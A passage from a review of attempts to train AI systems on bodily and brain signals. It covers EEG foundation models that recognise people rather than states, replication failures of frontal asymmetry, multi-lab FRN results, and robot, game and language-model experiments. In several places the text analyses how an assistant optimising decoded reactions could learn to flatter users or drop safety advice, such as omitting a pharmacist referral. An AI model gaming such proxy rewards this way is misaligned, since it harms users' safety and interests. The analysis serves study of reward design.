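*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) shows how this can make a decoder look much better than it is. The study examined three foundation models, large networks that first learn general patterns from many unlabelled recordings. One of its datasets contains 70 recordings from 17 people, labelled by how stressed each person reported being. Fourteen of the 17 had the same label on all their recordings, so a program could often get the label right just by recognising the person.

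Other researchers had reported an accuracy of 0.90 on this dataset, where guessing would score 0.5, but they had used the same people for training and testing. When Lin and colleagues tested the models only on new people, accuracy was between 0.43 and 0.50. A simpler program that used alpha asymmetry and other standard EEG measurements scored 0.51.

The same simple program did succeed on another task, distinguishing mental arithmetic from rest in new people with an accuracy of 0.85. Mental arithmetic has well-established effects on EEG, but researchers have not agreed on an EEG marker of chronic stress. Lin and colleagues describe one candidate, frontal asymmetry, as contested.

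Further training on the labels increased the share of variation in the models' internal representations that reflected people's identity. This share rose in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by between 10 and 63 percentage points. The share that reflected the label rose consistently only for mental arithmetic and Alzheimer's disease, which both have accepted EEG markers.

Lin and colleagues partly remedied this problem by mathematically removing the features that distinguished one person from another. This improved accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points in their main tests of conditions that change within a person. Approval also changes within a person, so a company could try the same method. However, one of the models still contained much information about identity after the removal, which a more complex program could recover. The method also can't detect approval if the recordings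 contain no signal of it.

Testing on new people is therefore necessary, but the company should also check whether its decoder can rank answers for the same person. Suppose one rater approves of 80 of 100 answers and another approves of 20. A program that only identifies the rater could predict approval for everything the first rater reads and disapproval for everything the second reads. It would be right 80 per cent of the time but give the same score to the answers a rater liked most and least.

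## Replication attempts and multi-laboratory studies

Researchers can guard against chance findings by repeating a study with new people and choosing the method before they see the data. Several teams have done this for frontal asymmetry, and others have begun to do it for the brain's responses to wins, losses and errors.

### Why small EEG studies mislead

Studies of differences between people usually involve weak relationships. In *The Methodology and Dataset of the CoScience EEG-Personality Project*, Paul, Short and colleagues (2022) cite a median correlation of 0.19 for such research and see little reason to expect stronger links between questionnaires and brain recordings. A study of 72 people has only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

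Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find, as the personality research showed. With 72 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be significant at the usual threshold. If the true correlation is 0.10, any significant result in the right direction is more than twice the true value. The next team may then base its sample size on the exaggerated figure.

EEG also gives researchers unusually many ways to get a significant result by accident. Before they measure anything, they have to filter out electrical interference, discard bad electrodes, remove blinks and cut the recording into pieces. Paul, Short and colleagues list 14 such steps with a total of 57 options, which combine into 18 million ways to clean a recording. They also count about 1,500 ways to measure the size of a brain response afterwards. Someone who ran 20 independent analyses on pure noise would have a 64 per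 cent chance of at least one significant result. Analyses of the same recordings overlap, so the real risk is lower, but researchers can still get a false positive in good faith by adjusting a filter until the results look sensible.

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan in advance. It stops researchers from picking whichever analysis happens to give the result they want, but it doesn't help if the plan is bad or the sample is too small. Multi-laboratory studies can recruit enough people, and they show whether an effect depends on one laboratory's equipment or staff.

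### The CoScience test of frontal asymmetry

CoScience, a German project, combined the two remedies. Its ten lead investigators all study personality with EEG. For each hypothesis, the team listed every analysis method it considered defensible, voted for a preferred one and preregistered it. It also planned to run at least 1,000 randomly chosen alternatives to see how much the main result depended on the choice of method. This resembles the multiverse analysis of depression, except that the team committed to one main analysis in advance.

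*Frontal Alpha Asymmetry as a Marker of Approach Motivation?* (Paul, Beauducel and colleagues, 2024) used the project's data from 740 people to test asymmetry both as a state and as a trait. The researchers recorded people at rest and during two tasks. In one, people saw a number and guessed whether a hidden number was higher or lower, with 0, 10 or 50 cents at stake. The computer fixed the outcomes beforehand so that everyone won and lost equally often. In the other, people looked at pictures ranging from erotic couples to trees. The researchers expected these situations to arouse different amounts of approach motivation.

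CoScience's *Visualisation of Forking Path Analysis*, an online tool for exploring the results, lists 24 effects that the team examined. Ten concern the situation, including the difference between winning and losing, the amount of money involved and people's ratings of the pictures. The other 14 concern personality, and most test whether a trait matters more in one situation than in another. These directly tested Kuper and others' defence of the weak personality results, that a strong drive towards rewards shows only when there is a reward to pursue.

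Paul, Beauducel and colleagues found that the tasks did not reliably change frontal asymmetry, and that asymmetry was unrelated to the traits participants reported. After adding Bayesian statistics and the alternative analyses, they concluded that they could not support asymmetry as a marker of approach motivation, either as a state or as a trait.

A study of 740 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.10, or an average shift between two situations of about a tenth of a standard deviation. It would miss a correlation of 0.06, the size Kuper's meta-analysis suggests, more than half the time. So a tiny link with personality could exist, which might interest a psychologist but would be of little use to a company.

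The result for the tasks matters more for AI. Winning money is about the simplest welcome event a laboratory can arrange. If asymmetry doesn't reliably distinguish wins from losses when researchers average over hundreds of people, it is unlikely to show which of two paragraphs one reader preferred.

A 13-laboratory experiment described below found that other brain responses distinguish wins from losses when only 10 cents are at stake. People's brains therefore register even trivial prizes, which weakens defenders' possible objection that 50 cents is too little to excite anyone. A better objection is that the average could hide opposite shifts in different people, but CoScience found no such pattern in the traits it measured.

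The study is also more credible because three of its authors, Jan Wacker, Erik Mueller and Jürgen Hennig, had earlier published one of the more striking positive results on frontal asymmetry and had no obvious reason to want a null result.

### The person who attaches the electrodes

That earlier result concerned the experimenter. In *Dopamine-D2-Receptor Blockade Reverses the Association Between Trait Approach Motivation and Frontal Asymmetry*, Wacker, Mueller and colleagues (2013) recorded resting brain activity in 181 young men after they took either a placebo or sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor. Women attached the electrodes. In the placebo group, men who scored higher on a questionnaire about approach motivation had relatively more left frontal activity (r = 0.27).

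About a year later, the researchers asked the men how attractive and how dominant their experimenter had seemed. The correlation was 0.36 among men in the placebo group whose experimenter had been rated more attractive than dominant, and 0.11 among the others. Wacker and colleagues concluded that an attractive experimenter makes a dull resting session a situation that invites approach, and that the asymmetry reflects personality only in such a situation.

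The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The two placebo subgroups had 44 and 41 men, and in groups that small, chance would often produce a difference as large as that between correlations of 0.36 and 0.11 (p is about 0.24). The paper's significant result came from a more complicated comparison that included the men on sulpiride, for whom the correlation was −0.39 with the attractive experimenters and 0.02 with the others. The classification of the experimenters also depended on 77 ratings of ten women, and another ten men replied that they couldn't remember their experimenter.

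De Pascalis, Sommer and Scacchia (2018), in *Resting Frontal Asymmetry and Reward Sensitivity Theory Motivational Traits*, found a different pattern in 162 women. They predicted that a young male experimenter would bring out the link between approach traits and frontal asymmetry, but impulsivity correlated more strongly with asymmetry when the experimenter was a woman (0.45) than when he was a man (0.17). The three other approach traits on the questionnaire had correlations close to zero in the whole sample.

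De Pascalis and colleagues suggest that some women may have been embarrassed in front of a man, or may not have found him attractive. Either is possible, but a theory that attributes a stronger link to attraction and a weaker one to embarrassment can fit almost any result. The study also had only two experimenters, so it can't separate the effect of their sex from other differences between them.

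CoScience designed a much better test. Its laboratories recruited both men and women, who rated their experimenter at the end of the session rather than a year later. Because masks were required during the pandemic, the team sent participants a photograph of the experimenter beforehand. CoScience's *Visualisation of Forking Path Analysis* covers this study, by Short and colleagues. It lists tests of the experimenter's sex and attractiveness, alone and in combination with personality, and repeats some of them with adjustments for mood, familiarity and relationship status. The tool plots the estimates for each effect but gives no overall verdict.

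If such effects are real, a company would have trouble removing them. A paid rater wearing a headband in an open-plan office might produce scores that depend on who is sitting opposite her, while the company would record only which answer she was reading. If the effects aren't real, they can't explain three decades of inconsistent findings on personality, and they are one of the main explanations offered.

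### Stress without a shift

In a master's thesis at the University of Twente, *Evaluating the reliability of relative frontal alpha asymmetry as a state-dependent correlate*, Bischoff (2024) makes a similar point about a much stronger stimulus than a small prize. Bischoff repeated a 2018 study by Zhang and colleagues in which people put both feet in painfully cold water. Zhang's team had reported that frontal alpha asymmetry changed during the immersion, and that resting asymmetry predicted how much of the stress hormone cortisol people released. Bischoff used a larger sample chosen by the same criteria, and a second sample that included women.

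The water raised cortisol, heart rate, blood pressure and reported stress in both samples, and none of these rose in the control condition. Frontal asymmetry did not change in either sample. Resting asymmetry was related to cortisol, as Zhang had found, but only in the all-male sample and in a somewhat different pattern.

The student thesis deserves less weight than a multi-laboratory study, but several independent measurements confirm that its participants were stressed. This rules out the usual explanation for a null result, that the participants weren't stressed in the first place. A marker that fails to detect this stress might also fail to detect a user's distress after an assistant gives them frightening medical advice.

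Social stress may have a different effect from cold water. In *Acute stress increases left hemispheric activity*, Berretz, Packheiser and colleagues (2022) found more left frontal activity while people were under social stress, but no change in resting EEG afterwards. One possible explanation for the difference between the two studies is that a social challenge calls for action, while cold water only has to be endured. That would fit the approach account, but it would also mean that a company's software would record approval when the assistant had put a reader under pressure.

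### A replication in the brain scanner

Brain scanners can locate activity in the frontal lobes far better than scalp electrodes can, so they offer an independent check on the theory behind the EEG index. In 2010, Berkman and Lieberman published an fMRI experiment that separated approach from pleasantness. Participants read an invented article about a tribe, the Nochmani, who eat insects and sweets but no meat or fungus. In the scanner, they saw pictures of food and indicated whether they would eat each item if they were Nochmani. Accepting a beetle meant approaching something unpleasant, and refusing a steak meant avoiding something pleasant. Approach was associated with relatively more activity on the left side of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, whether or not the food was appealing.

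Karpel, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *Replication of Prefrontal Asymmetry in Approach-Avoidance Motivation in fMRI*, preregistered a replication with 23 right-handed people and more trials per person. They did not find the main effect. The difference between approach and avoidance was −0.041 (95 per cent interval −0.110 to 0.028) on their scale, where a negative number means a shift to the left. The difference between pleasant and unpleasant food was practically zero (−0.003).

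The replication found part of the original pattern for unpleasant food, with more right-sided activity during avoidance than during approach. But activity did not clearly shift to the left during approach. In the original study, people with stronger approach motivation had more left-sided activity when they approached food, whereas in the replication they had more left-sided activity for pleasant food.

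Twenty-three people are too few to reject the theory, and the main estimate was in the predicted direction. Preregistration guards against selective reporting, but it can't narrow the interval, which is still wide enough to include a modest effect. The task was also fairly unemotional, since participants knew they wouldn't have to eat a beetle.

### Left-handers and a reversed score

Karpel and colleagues tested only right-handers because the asymmetry may be reversed in left-handers. They summarise two earlier studies by Brookshire and Casasanto, one using EEG and one using weak electrical brain stimulation, that both linked approach motivation to the left side of the brain in right-handers and the right side in left-handers.

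Brookshire and Casasanto explain this with their sword and shield hypothesis. People tend to use their dominant hand to reach for things or attack, and the other hand to fend things off, as a soldier holds a sword in one hand and a shield in the other. Each side of the brain controls the opposite hand. If the side that controls the dominant hand also supports the motivation to approach things, that motivation should be on the left in right-handers and on the right in left-handers.

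A reversed sign would be a consistent error in a reward signal rather than noise, so more data would make it worse. Suppose a decoder based on asymmetry picks the answer a right-handed reader prefers 60 per cent of the time. If a left-handed reader's asymmetry is a mirror image, the same decoder picks the answer she prefers 40 per cent of the time. After 100 readings of her reactions to the same two kinds of answer, there is about a 97 per cent chance that the majority would favour the kind she likes less. An assistant that adapted to her individually would therefore learn to give her that kind.

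A company that trained one assistant on all its users' scores might not notice that left-handers' scores were reversed. If one user in ten is left-handed and everyone reacts equally strongly, the reversed scores cancel some of the others and reduce the average response by a fifth. The assistant would then follow the right-handed majority, and left-handers' scores would only weaken that majority's influence.

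A company could easily ask users which hand they write with as a precaution, but handedness is a matter of degree, and nobody knows at what point the relationship between asymmetry and approach motivation would reverse. The sulpiride experiment suggests that a drug can also reverse it, and asking users about drugs would be much harder. Each finding comes from a single study of an index that performed badly in CoScience's larger test, so both need replication. The two findings can't explain CoScience's null result, because the project admitted only right-handed people and excluded anyone on prescription drugs.

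### Wins, losses and surprise in 13 laboratories

The brain's responses to outcomes have fared better in replication attempts. In the international #EEGManyLabs project, groups of laboratories jointly repeat influential EEG experiments, including a 2005 study of the FRN and the P300 by Hajcak and colleagues.

In an experiment by Hajcak and colleagues, participants chose one of four doors, hoping to find a 10-cent prize behind it. Before each choice they learned that the chance of winning was 25, 50 or 75 per cent, so wins varied in how expected they were. The researchers reported that the FRN was larger for losses than for wins, regardless of how expected the outcome was, and that the P300 was larger for unexpected outcomes, whether good or bad. They tested only 17 people in this version of the experiment and 12 in another.

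Paul, Angus and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the electrophysiological correlates of valence and expectancy in reward processing*, repeated the first version in 13 laboratories, with a planned sample of 325 people and 240 choices each. The neat division did not survive, because each response turned out to depend on both things:

| Response | Differed between wins and losses | Depended on how expected the outcome was |
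|---|---|---|
| FRN, original | Yes | No |
| FRN, replication | Yes | Yes |
| P300, original | No | Yes |
| P300, replication | Yes | Yes |

The two positive findings replicated, but the two null findings did not. This would be expected if the original sample was large enough to detect strong effects but too small to detect weaker ones. In the replication, the difference in FRN between losses and wins was largest when the outcome was unexpected, and the P300 was largest for wins. These results were consistent across several methods of analysis.

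So the FRN tracks both whether an outcome is good or bad and how surprising it is. This broadly agrees with Holroyd and Coles's 2002 theory that the FRN reflects a prediction error, the gap between what someone expected and what happened.

A company should think hard before using prediction errors as a reward, because they can give an excellent assistant and a mediocre one the same total. Suppose a reader's response to each answer equals its value, 1 for good and 0 for bad, minus the value she expected. If one assistant gives her nine good answers out of ten and she has come to expect this, each good answer produces a response of 0.1 and the bad one produces −0.9, which add up to zero. If another assistant is right half the time and she has come to expect that, its five good answers produce 0.5 each and its five bad ones −0.5 each, which also add up to zero.

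The problem is smaller if the company compares two answers to the same question, because the reader's expectation is the same for both and cancels out, so the better answer gets the higher score. Real FRNs won't follow this formula exactly, but the 13 laboratories' results justify recording what a reader has come to expect along with her brain's response.

The P300 is an even less direct sign of approval. It was larger for wins, but it also grows with surprise, so a large P300 could follow either a shocking mistake or a delightful answer.

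### Errors that matter more

The error-related negativity (ERN) is a brain signal that appears within about a tenth of a second of a person's own mistake. It is related to the error-related potentials (ErrPs) that some researchers use to train robots. In a 2005 study, Hajcak and colleagues reported that the ERN was larger when participants lost more points for a mistake or when someone was evaluating them.

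A multi-laboratory replication is under way. *Revisiting the link between error significance and the error-related negativity* describes a plan to repeat both experiments, with at least 126 people in each, to test whether the ERN grows with the importance of an error. Nobody seriously doubts that the response exists, so the results will mainly affect how researchers interpret its size.

Either outcome would be useful for oversight. If the ERN does grow with the stakes, and ErrPs behave the same way, serious errors might produce a clearer signal in a supervisor's brain than trivial ones. But the signal might also weaken when the supervisor is bored or unobserved, so a company that set its detection threshold in a laboratory, with an experimenter watching, could miss errors once the supervisor was working alone.

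### From a group average to a single event

The FRN and P300 have a clearly better replication record than frontal asymmetry. Thirteen laboratories confirmed that both respond to outcomes, whereas the largest test of asymmetry found no reliable response to wins, pictures or anything else tested. But an average over thousands of events can be very precise even when the signal from any single event is almost unreadable.

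Suppose losses shift the FRN by 2 microvolts on average, while the response to a single outcome varies by about 10 microvolts from trial to trial. If 325 people each saw 120 wins and 120 losses, with the same average shift in everyone, the average difference would be about 28 times its standard error. But a program comparing the FRN after one win and one loss would correctly identify which was which only about 56 per cent of the time. To be right 90 per cent of the time, it would have to average the responses to about 82 wins and 82 losses.

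The voltages are invented. A decoder that uses many electrodes and the full time course of the response could do considerably better than one that measures a single peak.

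## Experiments that train robots and game agents on bodily signals

A decoder that uses many electrodes can sometimes recognise a reaction to a single event. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used such a decoder to train a simulated robot arm. Other researchers have tried to train robots and game characters on people's facial expressions or on changes in the brain's blood oxygen.

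### From a watcher's reaction to a robot's reward

In the intended set-up, a person in an EEG cap watches a robot arm carry a can across a cluttered table. The arm swings too close to a bottle, the person notices, and her brain produces an ErrP. Software takes a two-second piece of the recording aligned with that moment and passes it to a decoder, which estimates the probability that she perceived an error. The software converts this probability into a small reward or penalty and adds it to the arm's reward for the task itself. A learning algorithm then adjusts the arm's policy, the rules for choosing its moves, and the arm tries again.

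Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, write the combined reward as

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

where *p* is the decoder's estimate of the probability of a perceived error, and α is the weight that the researchers give to the person's reaction. With a weight of 0.3, a move that the decoder considers 90 per cent likely to be an error costs the arm 0.12, and a move with a probability of 20 per cent earns it 0.09. At 50 per cent the decoder is merely guessing, and the reward doesn't change.

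The task reward in these experiments is sparse, which means the arm receives it for only a few kinds of event. It gets a bonus for delivering the can and a penalty for hitting an obstacle. An untrained arm almost never delivers the can, so it has little to learn from. A person's reactions could provide feedback long before its first delivery.

Both studies used a small neural network called EEGNet as the decoder. Two seconds of EEG from 32 electrodes, at 256 readings a second, come to about 16,000 numbers. The network learns which rhythms and combinations of electrodes distinguish errors from other events. Kim and colleagues trained it on 11 people and tested it on a twelfth to see how it would do with someone new, repeating this for all 12. For most people it was right 70 to 90 per cent of the time, but for some it was barely better than guessing.

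Mistakes that the watcher doesn't notice produce no ErrP, so she has to keep watching the arm and know what it should do. A correct but unexpected move might also produce an ErrP, because researchers elicit ErrPs with robot actions that violate people's expectations, and surprise affects the related FRN too. An arm that found a better but unfamiliar route might therefore lose reward, at least until the watcher got used to it.

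### A robot arm and 12 stored recordings

In both studies, the researchers replayed public EEG recordings instead of measuring anyone's brain activity while the arm learned. The recordings, published in 2019, were of 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes.

In the first study, Kim and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding the arm. One used only the sparse task reward, another added a hand-designed reward for staying near an ideal path, and the third added the decoded EEG instead. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in none of its test attempts with the sparse reward alone, 39 per cent with EEG and 54 per cent with the hand-designed reward. Of the three weights they tried for the EEG, the highest, 0.7, worked best.

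Kim and colleagues call the results with EEG and with the hand-made reward comparable, which overstates their similarity given the gap of 15 percentage points. The arm trained on EEG also took less direct paths. They consider this natural because people prefer a robot to keep its distance from obstacles, even if it takes longer. That may be true of people in general, but the 12 people whose EEG was recorded never saw this arm's paths, so their EEG can't show which paths they would have preferred.

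In the second study, Kim and colleagues trained the arm for longer and varied the weight more finely:

| Weight on the EEG feedback (α) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |

A moderate weight seemed to help, but the arm performed worse with the largest one than with no EEG. Kim and colleagues suggest that a large weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm too cautious. The formula may contribute to this, because it rewards the arm for every move that looks harmless, including moves that bring the can no closer to its goal. Some of the differences could also be due to chance. The success rates varied widely, with a spread of 0.32 to 0.45 around each average, and choosing the best of five weights after seeing the results makes the gain look larger.

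The two studies are not fully independent, since they share two authors and recordings from the same 12 people. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim's master's thesis, reports the first experiment again with the same results, so it adds no evidence.

A more serious problem is that the people were reacting to another robot, and the researchers don't explain how their software matched the recordings to the arm's moves. If it played them in order, a reaction to the other robot's mistake could follow a good move by the arm. The feedback would then contain no information about what the arm had done, and any improvement would need another explanation. If the software instead played an "error" recording whenever the arm made an error, it could already identify the wrong moves. The experiment would then show how well an arm can learn when a decoder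 adds errors to a correct signal, but not that a person's brain can supply information the software lacks.

Replayed recordings also can't change in response to the arm. At the start of training, an arm makes mistakes constantly, and a live watcher might come to expect them or stop paying attention. Either could weaken her ErrPs when her feedback would be most useful.

These limits don't apply to all ErrP research. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier teams often used an ErrP as an alarm that triggered a correction to the robot's behaviour once the decoder's confidence was high enough. Many of those systems needed calibration for each user.

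### Faces as feedback

Researchers tried to train agents on facial expressions several years earlier. The largest of these studies, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), recruited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 at a science museum in Amsterdam and obtained usable data from 498. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes training a character in Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros, by pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it, while a camera filmed the visitor's face.

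Li and colleagues told some visitors that their facial expressions would train the character too. In fact only the key presses did, because the researchers could not yet decode faces accurately enough in real time. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that compared their character with those of family or friends in the same room.

Afterwards, the researchers trained a neural network to guess from a two-second video clip whether the visitor had pressed the reward key or the punishment key. They had about 207,000 key presses and tested the network on people it had not seen before. Its accuracy in the four groups was as follows, with guessing at about 50 per cent:

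| | Not told to use their faces | Told to use their faces |
|---|---|---|
| No leaderboard | 66% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 78% |

Visitors exaggerated their expressions when they were trying to teach with their faces, which made the expressions easier to decode. Competition also made faces more expressive, without any instruction. A company that uses spontaneous reactions should therefore expect results closer to the left-hand column, and probably to its upper figure if the user has nothing at stake. Even that figure may be optimistic, because the clips were all centred on a key press, so the network didn't have to detect when a person reacted or whether she was reacting to the game.

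Li and colleagues then simulated replacing the key presses with the decoded expressions. The character received no reward from the game itself. In the three groups with lower accuracy, it did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the group with 78 per cent accuracy, it reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 when the simulation used the correct key for every press. Both scores are low, since finishing a level earns 100 points.

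Scores later fell even when the simulation used the correct keys. Li and colleagues think this was partly because visitors had begun to teach the character tricks that earn no points, such as picking up mushrooms. A low score can therefore mean that the character learned what its trainer wanted rather than what the game rewards.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did not ask people to teach an agent. They told participants only that the study was recording their reactions for research, and paid them according to how well the agent did so that they would care about the result. The agent drove a taxi around a grid, gaining 6 points for picking up a passenger and losing 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car.

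Seventeen people watched while a camera recorded their faces and head movements. Six of the researchers first tried to do the decoder's job by watching the recordings, with the objects disguised, and working out which object was worth most. Five of the six did better than chance on average, but only one did so convincingly. This suggests the faces contained some information, but even attentive humans found it hard to use.

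A neural network trained on the recordings also ranked the objects better than chance. Cui and colleagues then tested it live with ten new people. As each person watched, the agent updated its estimate of what the objects were worth and changed its driving accordingly. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than an agent that moved at random. In seven, its final estimate was accurate enough for it to drive optimally.

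This small test is stronger evidence than the robot-arm studies in one respect, because live reactions changed the behaviour of the agent that caused them. But random driving is an easy baseline to beat, and the agent had very little to learn. Three objects can be ranked in only six ways, so a few informative reactions may be enough to identify the right order. An AI assistant would have to learn which answers people approve of from a far larger set of possibilities.

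Cui and colleagues also warn that people who know a system is adapting to their reactions may change those reactions to manipulate it. This is a reason to doubt that bodily feedback is hard to fake, at least when it comes from facial expressions.

### Blood oxygen and the NEURO-LOOP project

Santaniello and colleagues later applied a similar approach to the brain in a project called NEURO-LOOP, recording 25 people with an fNIRS headband. They chose brain signals partly because some facial methods require people to adjust their expressions deliberately. Participants watched or controlled agents in three tasks: moving a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft between flags, and flying a cartoon bird through gaps between pipes.

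The researchers set the software to make agents fail some of the time while people watched. A robot might move smoothly to the wrong place, which they labelled suboptimal, or jerk about and drop the block, which they labelled worst-case. They trained programs to infer the agent's performance from five to seven seconds of fNIRS data. This first study tested only the decoding and did not use it to train an agent.

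The researchers report F1 scores, which combine the share of real cases a program catches with the share of its detections that are correct. The table gives averages over the three tasks, for both watching and controlling:

| Whose recordings the program had to classify | Good or bad | Good, suboptimal or worst-case |
|---|---|---|
| People whose other recordings it had trained on | 0.67 | 0.46 |
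| New people | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| New people, after calibration | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With new people, the programs were no better than guessing. Santaniello and colleagues then calibrated them by training them further on about a fifth of the new person's data. They report gains of 17 and 41 per cent, but these are relative to the scores before calibration. The rise from 0.49 to 0.55 is nearer 13 per cent, and it leaves the program only slightly better than guessing.

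The scores for familiar people may be too high. Santaniello and colleagues took a new piece of recording every one or two seconds, so neighbouring pieces overlapped by several seconds. Neighbouring pieces also usually had the same label, because an agent that had started to fail kept failing until the end of the attempt. If the researchers split the pieces into training and test sets at random, a program could label many of the test pieces correctly by matching them to near-identical training pieces. They don't say whether they kept neighbouring pieces in the same set.

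In July 2026 the project published a study that did train an agent, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026). It used stored recordings from 21 people. The study also used replay but avoided the matching problem of the EEG studies. The dataset contained every move the robot had made, along with the brain activity of the person watching or controlling it. The new arm learned from those same moves, so each reaction stayed attached to the move that caused it. Nobody reacted to the new arm's own moves.

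The researchers tried the decoded signal in several places. Adding it to the reward, which is what the EEG studies did, made little or no difference. Using it to decide which stored moves the arm should study most helped slightly. The best results came from adjusting the arm's Q-values, its estimates of how much total reward will follow from a given move:

adjusted Q = β × (Q + c × μ)

Here *c* is the decoder's confidence in its label, μ is the typical Q-value of moves with that label, and β is a weight. Suppose a move's estimated Q-value is 2.0, and good moves are typically worth 3.0. If the decoder is 70 per cent confident that the move was good and β is 1, the estimate rises to 4.1. If it is equally confident that the move was bad, and bad moves are typically worth 1.0, the estimate rises only to 2.7. The arm will therefore favour moves labelled good.

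To test whether the brain signal was responsible for the gains, the researchers flipped some of the decoder's labels at random. The gains shrank as they flipped more, which suggests that the labels mattered. But flipping half of the good-or-bad labels makes them random, and agents trained this way on data from people who only watched still did about as well as agents with the three-class decoder, which mostly beat agents trained without a brain signal. So part of the improvement seems to have come from the adjustment itself rather than from the watchers' brain signals.

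The benefit also appeared only when the arm received the stored data early in training. Once it was succeeding in more than about a fifth of its attempts, the signal no longer helped. The decoders had already trained on the people whose recordings they labelled, so the study doesn't show that the method would work with new people.

Santaniello and colleagues point out another limit. They labelled each move by how close it was to what a near-optimal program would have done, and assumed that the person watching would agree. A decoder trained on these labels estimates whether the robot performed well, which may have little to do with whether the person approved, especially since participants called some of the watching tasks "boring".

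### Signals from inside the brain

Recording from inside the brain might measure preference more directly. Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025), in *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, analysed recordings from electrodes in the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys. This region, at the bottom of the frontal lobes, helps represent how much an animal values something. In each trial, a monkey chose between two pictures, each worth one to five drops of juice.

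A program predicted the monkey's choice better than chance from 0.6 seconds of activity in about 28 neurons. It did so even when both pictures were worth the same amount of juice, so it seems to have detected the monkey's preference at that moment and not just the size of the reward. It needed relatively little training, with as few as 126 trials per session, but the researchers had to retrain it for every session because the electrodes picked up different neurons on different days.

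Even when one picture was worth much more than the other and the monkeys almost always chose it, the program's accuracy was well below 100 per cent. So electrodes inside a region that represents value did not fully predict a simple choice about juice. Rouse and colleagues suggest recording more neurons or trying other regions, such as the amygdala. The program also predicted wanting, which in a person can differ from considered endorsement.

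The study also analyzed stored data, and nobody used the predictions to train another system. The program predicted choices much earlier when the researchers gave it information about which pictures the monkey had seen. Those early predictions relied mainly on brain activity that the program forecast from the pictures, and removing its direct analysis of the recorded activity made little difference. A decoder that receives both an AI answer and the reader's EEG could likewise come to rely mainly on the answer.

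### Why noisy signals could help

In most of these experiments, a signal that was often wrong still seemed to improve learning. One reason is that the tasks had clear right and wrong moves. Everyone agrees that a robot shouldn't drop the block, and the mistake is easy to see. If a decoder mislabels one move in five at random, the average difference in feedback between good and bad moves shrinks to 60 per cent of its full size, but good moves still get better feedback on average, and an agent can learn from that with enough repetition. But the reader of a grant application or a medical explanation may not know whether the answer is right, so her reaction could be wrong in the same direction every time.

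The robot arms also kept their task reward. Even when the decoder misjudged a movement, the arm earned its bonus only by delivering the can. Results can be much weaker without a task reward. In Li's simulation, feedback decoded from faces alone hardly beat random feedback in three of the four groups. The task also gave researchers an independent measure of success, which showed that a weight of 0.3 helped and 0.5 did harm. A company that used brain signals because it had no other measure of approval couldn't choose the weight this way. It would first need a trustworthy sample of considered judgements to check against.

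Finally, the agents had almost no influence over the people whose reactions trained them. In the replay studies they had none, because the recordings were finished before training began. In the live test, the taxi could change what happened on the screen, but it could not make someone smile at a crash.

Li and colleagues describe a robot tutor that Gordon and colleagues tested with 34 preschool children over two months. Software estimated from each child's face how pleasant their feelings were and how engaged they were, and the robot used these estimates as a reward to adapt how it motivated that child. Other researchers have adjusted a robot's jokes according to the audience's smiles and laughter. Getting a laugh is a comedian's task, but a child working with a tutor can smile because they learned a new word or because they heard a funny noise, and a reward based on the child's face may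 be the same for both.

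## Experiments and proposals for language and image models

Reactions to an AI assistant's answer are harder to interpret than reactions to a robot dropping a block, because the answer takes time to read and its mistakes may go unnoticed. Suppose a woman asks how much of a painkiller she can take with her other medicine, and the assistant replies with 300 words, which take her 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The ninth sentence gives a dose that is dangerous for her, but she doesn't know this and reads it calmly. The tenth tells her to check with a pharmacist, which irritates her for five seconds. If the company's software averages her reactions over the whole answer, her irritation registers at a fifteenth of its strength. If the software uses the strongest reaction, it picks out the advice about the pharmacist, and the assistant learns to omit such advice.

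Pictures are easier to judge. A viewer takes one in within seconds and can compare it with what she asked for.

### Film reviews

Harada and Oseki tested whether EEG could supply the preferences for training a language model. They used a public dataset of EEG and eye movements recorded while 12 people read 400 sentences from film reviews, of which 140 were positive, 137 neutral and 123 negative.

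The participants read sentences one at a time and tried to work out the sentiment of each, but never said which ones they liked. Harada and Oseki created the preferences afterwards by pairing each positive sentence with neutral and negative ones and treating the positive one as preferred. But a reader can recognise that a review is positive and still dislike it, so a decoder trained on these labels could at best detect recognition of praise rather than approval of the sentence.

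The decoder was a version of the language model Llama 3 that gives each text a score instead of predicting the next word. For every word, it received numbers representing the word itself and another 840 numbers from the EEG recorded while the reader's eyes rested on it. Harada and Oseki tested two versions of Llama, with and without the EEG, and counted how often the decoder gave the positive sentence the higher score:

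| What the decoder received | Llama 3 | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

Most of the decoder's performance came from the text. Adding the EEG improved it by 3.6 percentage points in one version and 2.5 in the other. Harada and Oseki did not test the EEG alone, so how well the decoder would have done without the text is unknown. They argue that the EEG must contain relevant information because noise made the decoder worse. That is reasonable, but noise is a weak comparison because hundreds of meaningless numbers per word can impair a decoder.

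They trained the decoder on nine-tenths of the sentences and tested it on the rest. This shows that it can handle new sentences, but not that it would work for a new reader, or for the same reader on another day.

### From decoded preferences to a language model

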